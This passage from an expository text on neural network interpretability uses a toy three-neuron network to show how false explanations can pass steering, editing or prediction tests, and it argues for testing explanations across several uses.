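The three-neuron network from earlier shows that a false explanation can even predict errors better than the true one. Its output is $h_1+2h_3$, the second neuron is an idle copy of $v$, and the third is normally 0. Suppose that on an unfamiliar input with $v=1$ the first neuron is wrong, so the activation is (−1, 1, 0) and the output is −1. Counterfactual simulation along the true direction, (1, 0, 0), copies −1 into the first neuron on every known prompt. The resulting outputs all match the wrong answer, so the score is 1 and the method misses the error. Copying along the misleading direction, (0, 0.71, 0.71), makes every known prompt output 1. None of these outputs match the network's answer, so the score is 0 and the method correctly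 flags an error.

If the idle neuron were wrong instead, the activation would be (1, −1, 0) and the output would be correct. The misleading direction would wrongly predict an error, and the true direction would not. So which direction predicts errors better depends on which neuron fails more often.

| Use | What success can reveal | A false explanation that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Later layers respond to a change in the predicted way | A pathway that the network doesn't normally use |
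| Editing | Changing these weights changes the behaviour, and retraining shows how durable the change is | A fact stored elsewhere that the edit merely overrides |
| Prediction | The variable's normal state carries information about behaviour on new inputs | An idle copy of the variable, or a sign that the input is difficult |

Testing an explanation in several uses rules out more false explanations than testing it in any one. A sign of difficulty may predict errors, but writing it into another prompt shouldn't produce a specific new answer. A dormant pathway that carries no information about the input can steer the network but can't predict when it will fail. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network could still pass both tests, because it combines an idle copy with a dormant pathway. In the network that adds three numbers in one step, the two false rival hypotheses would probably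 do equally well in all three uses.
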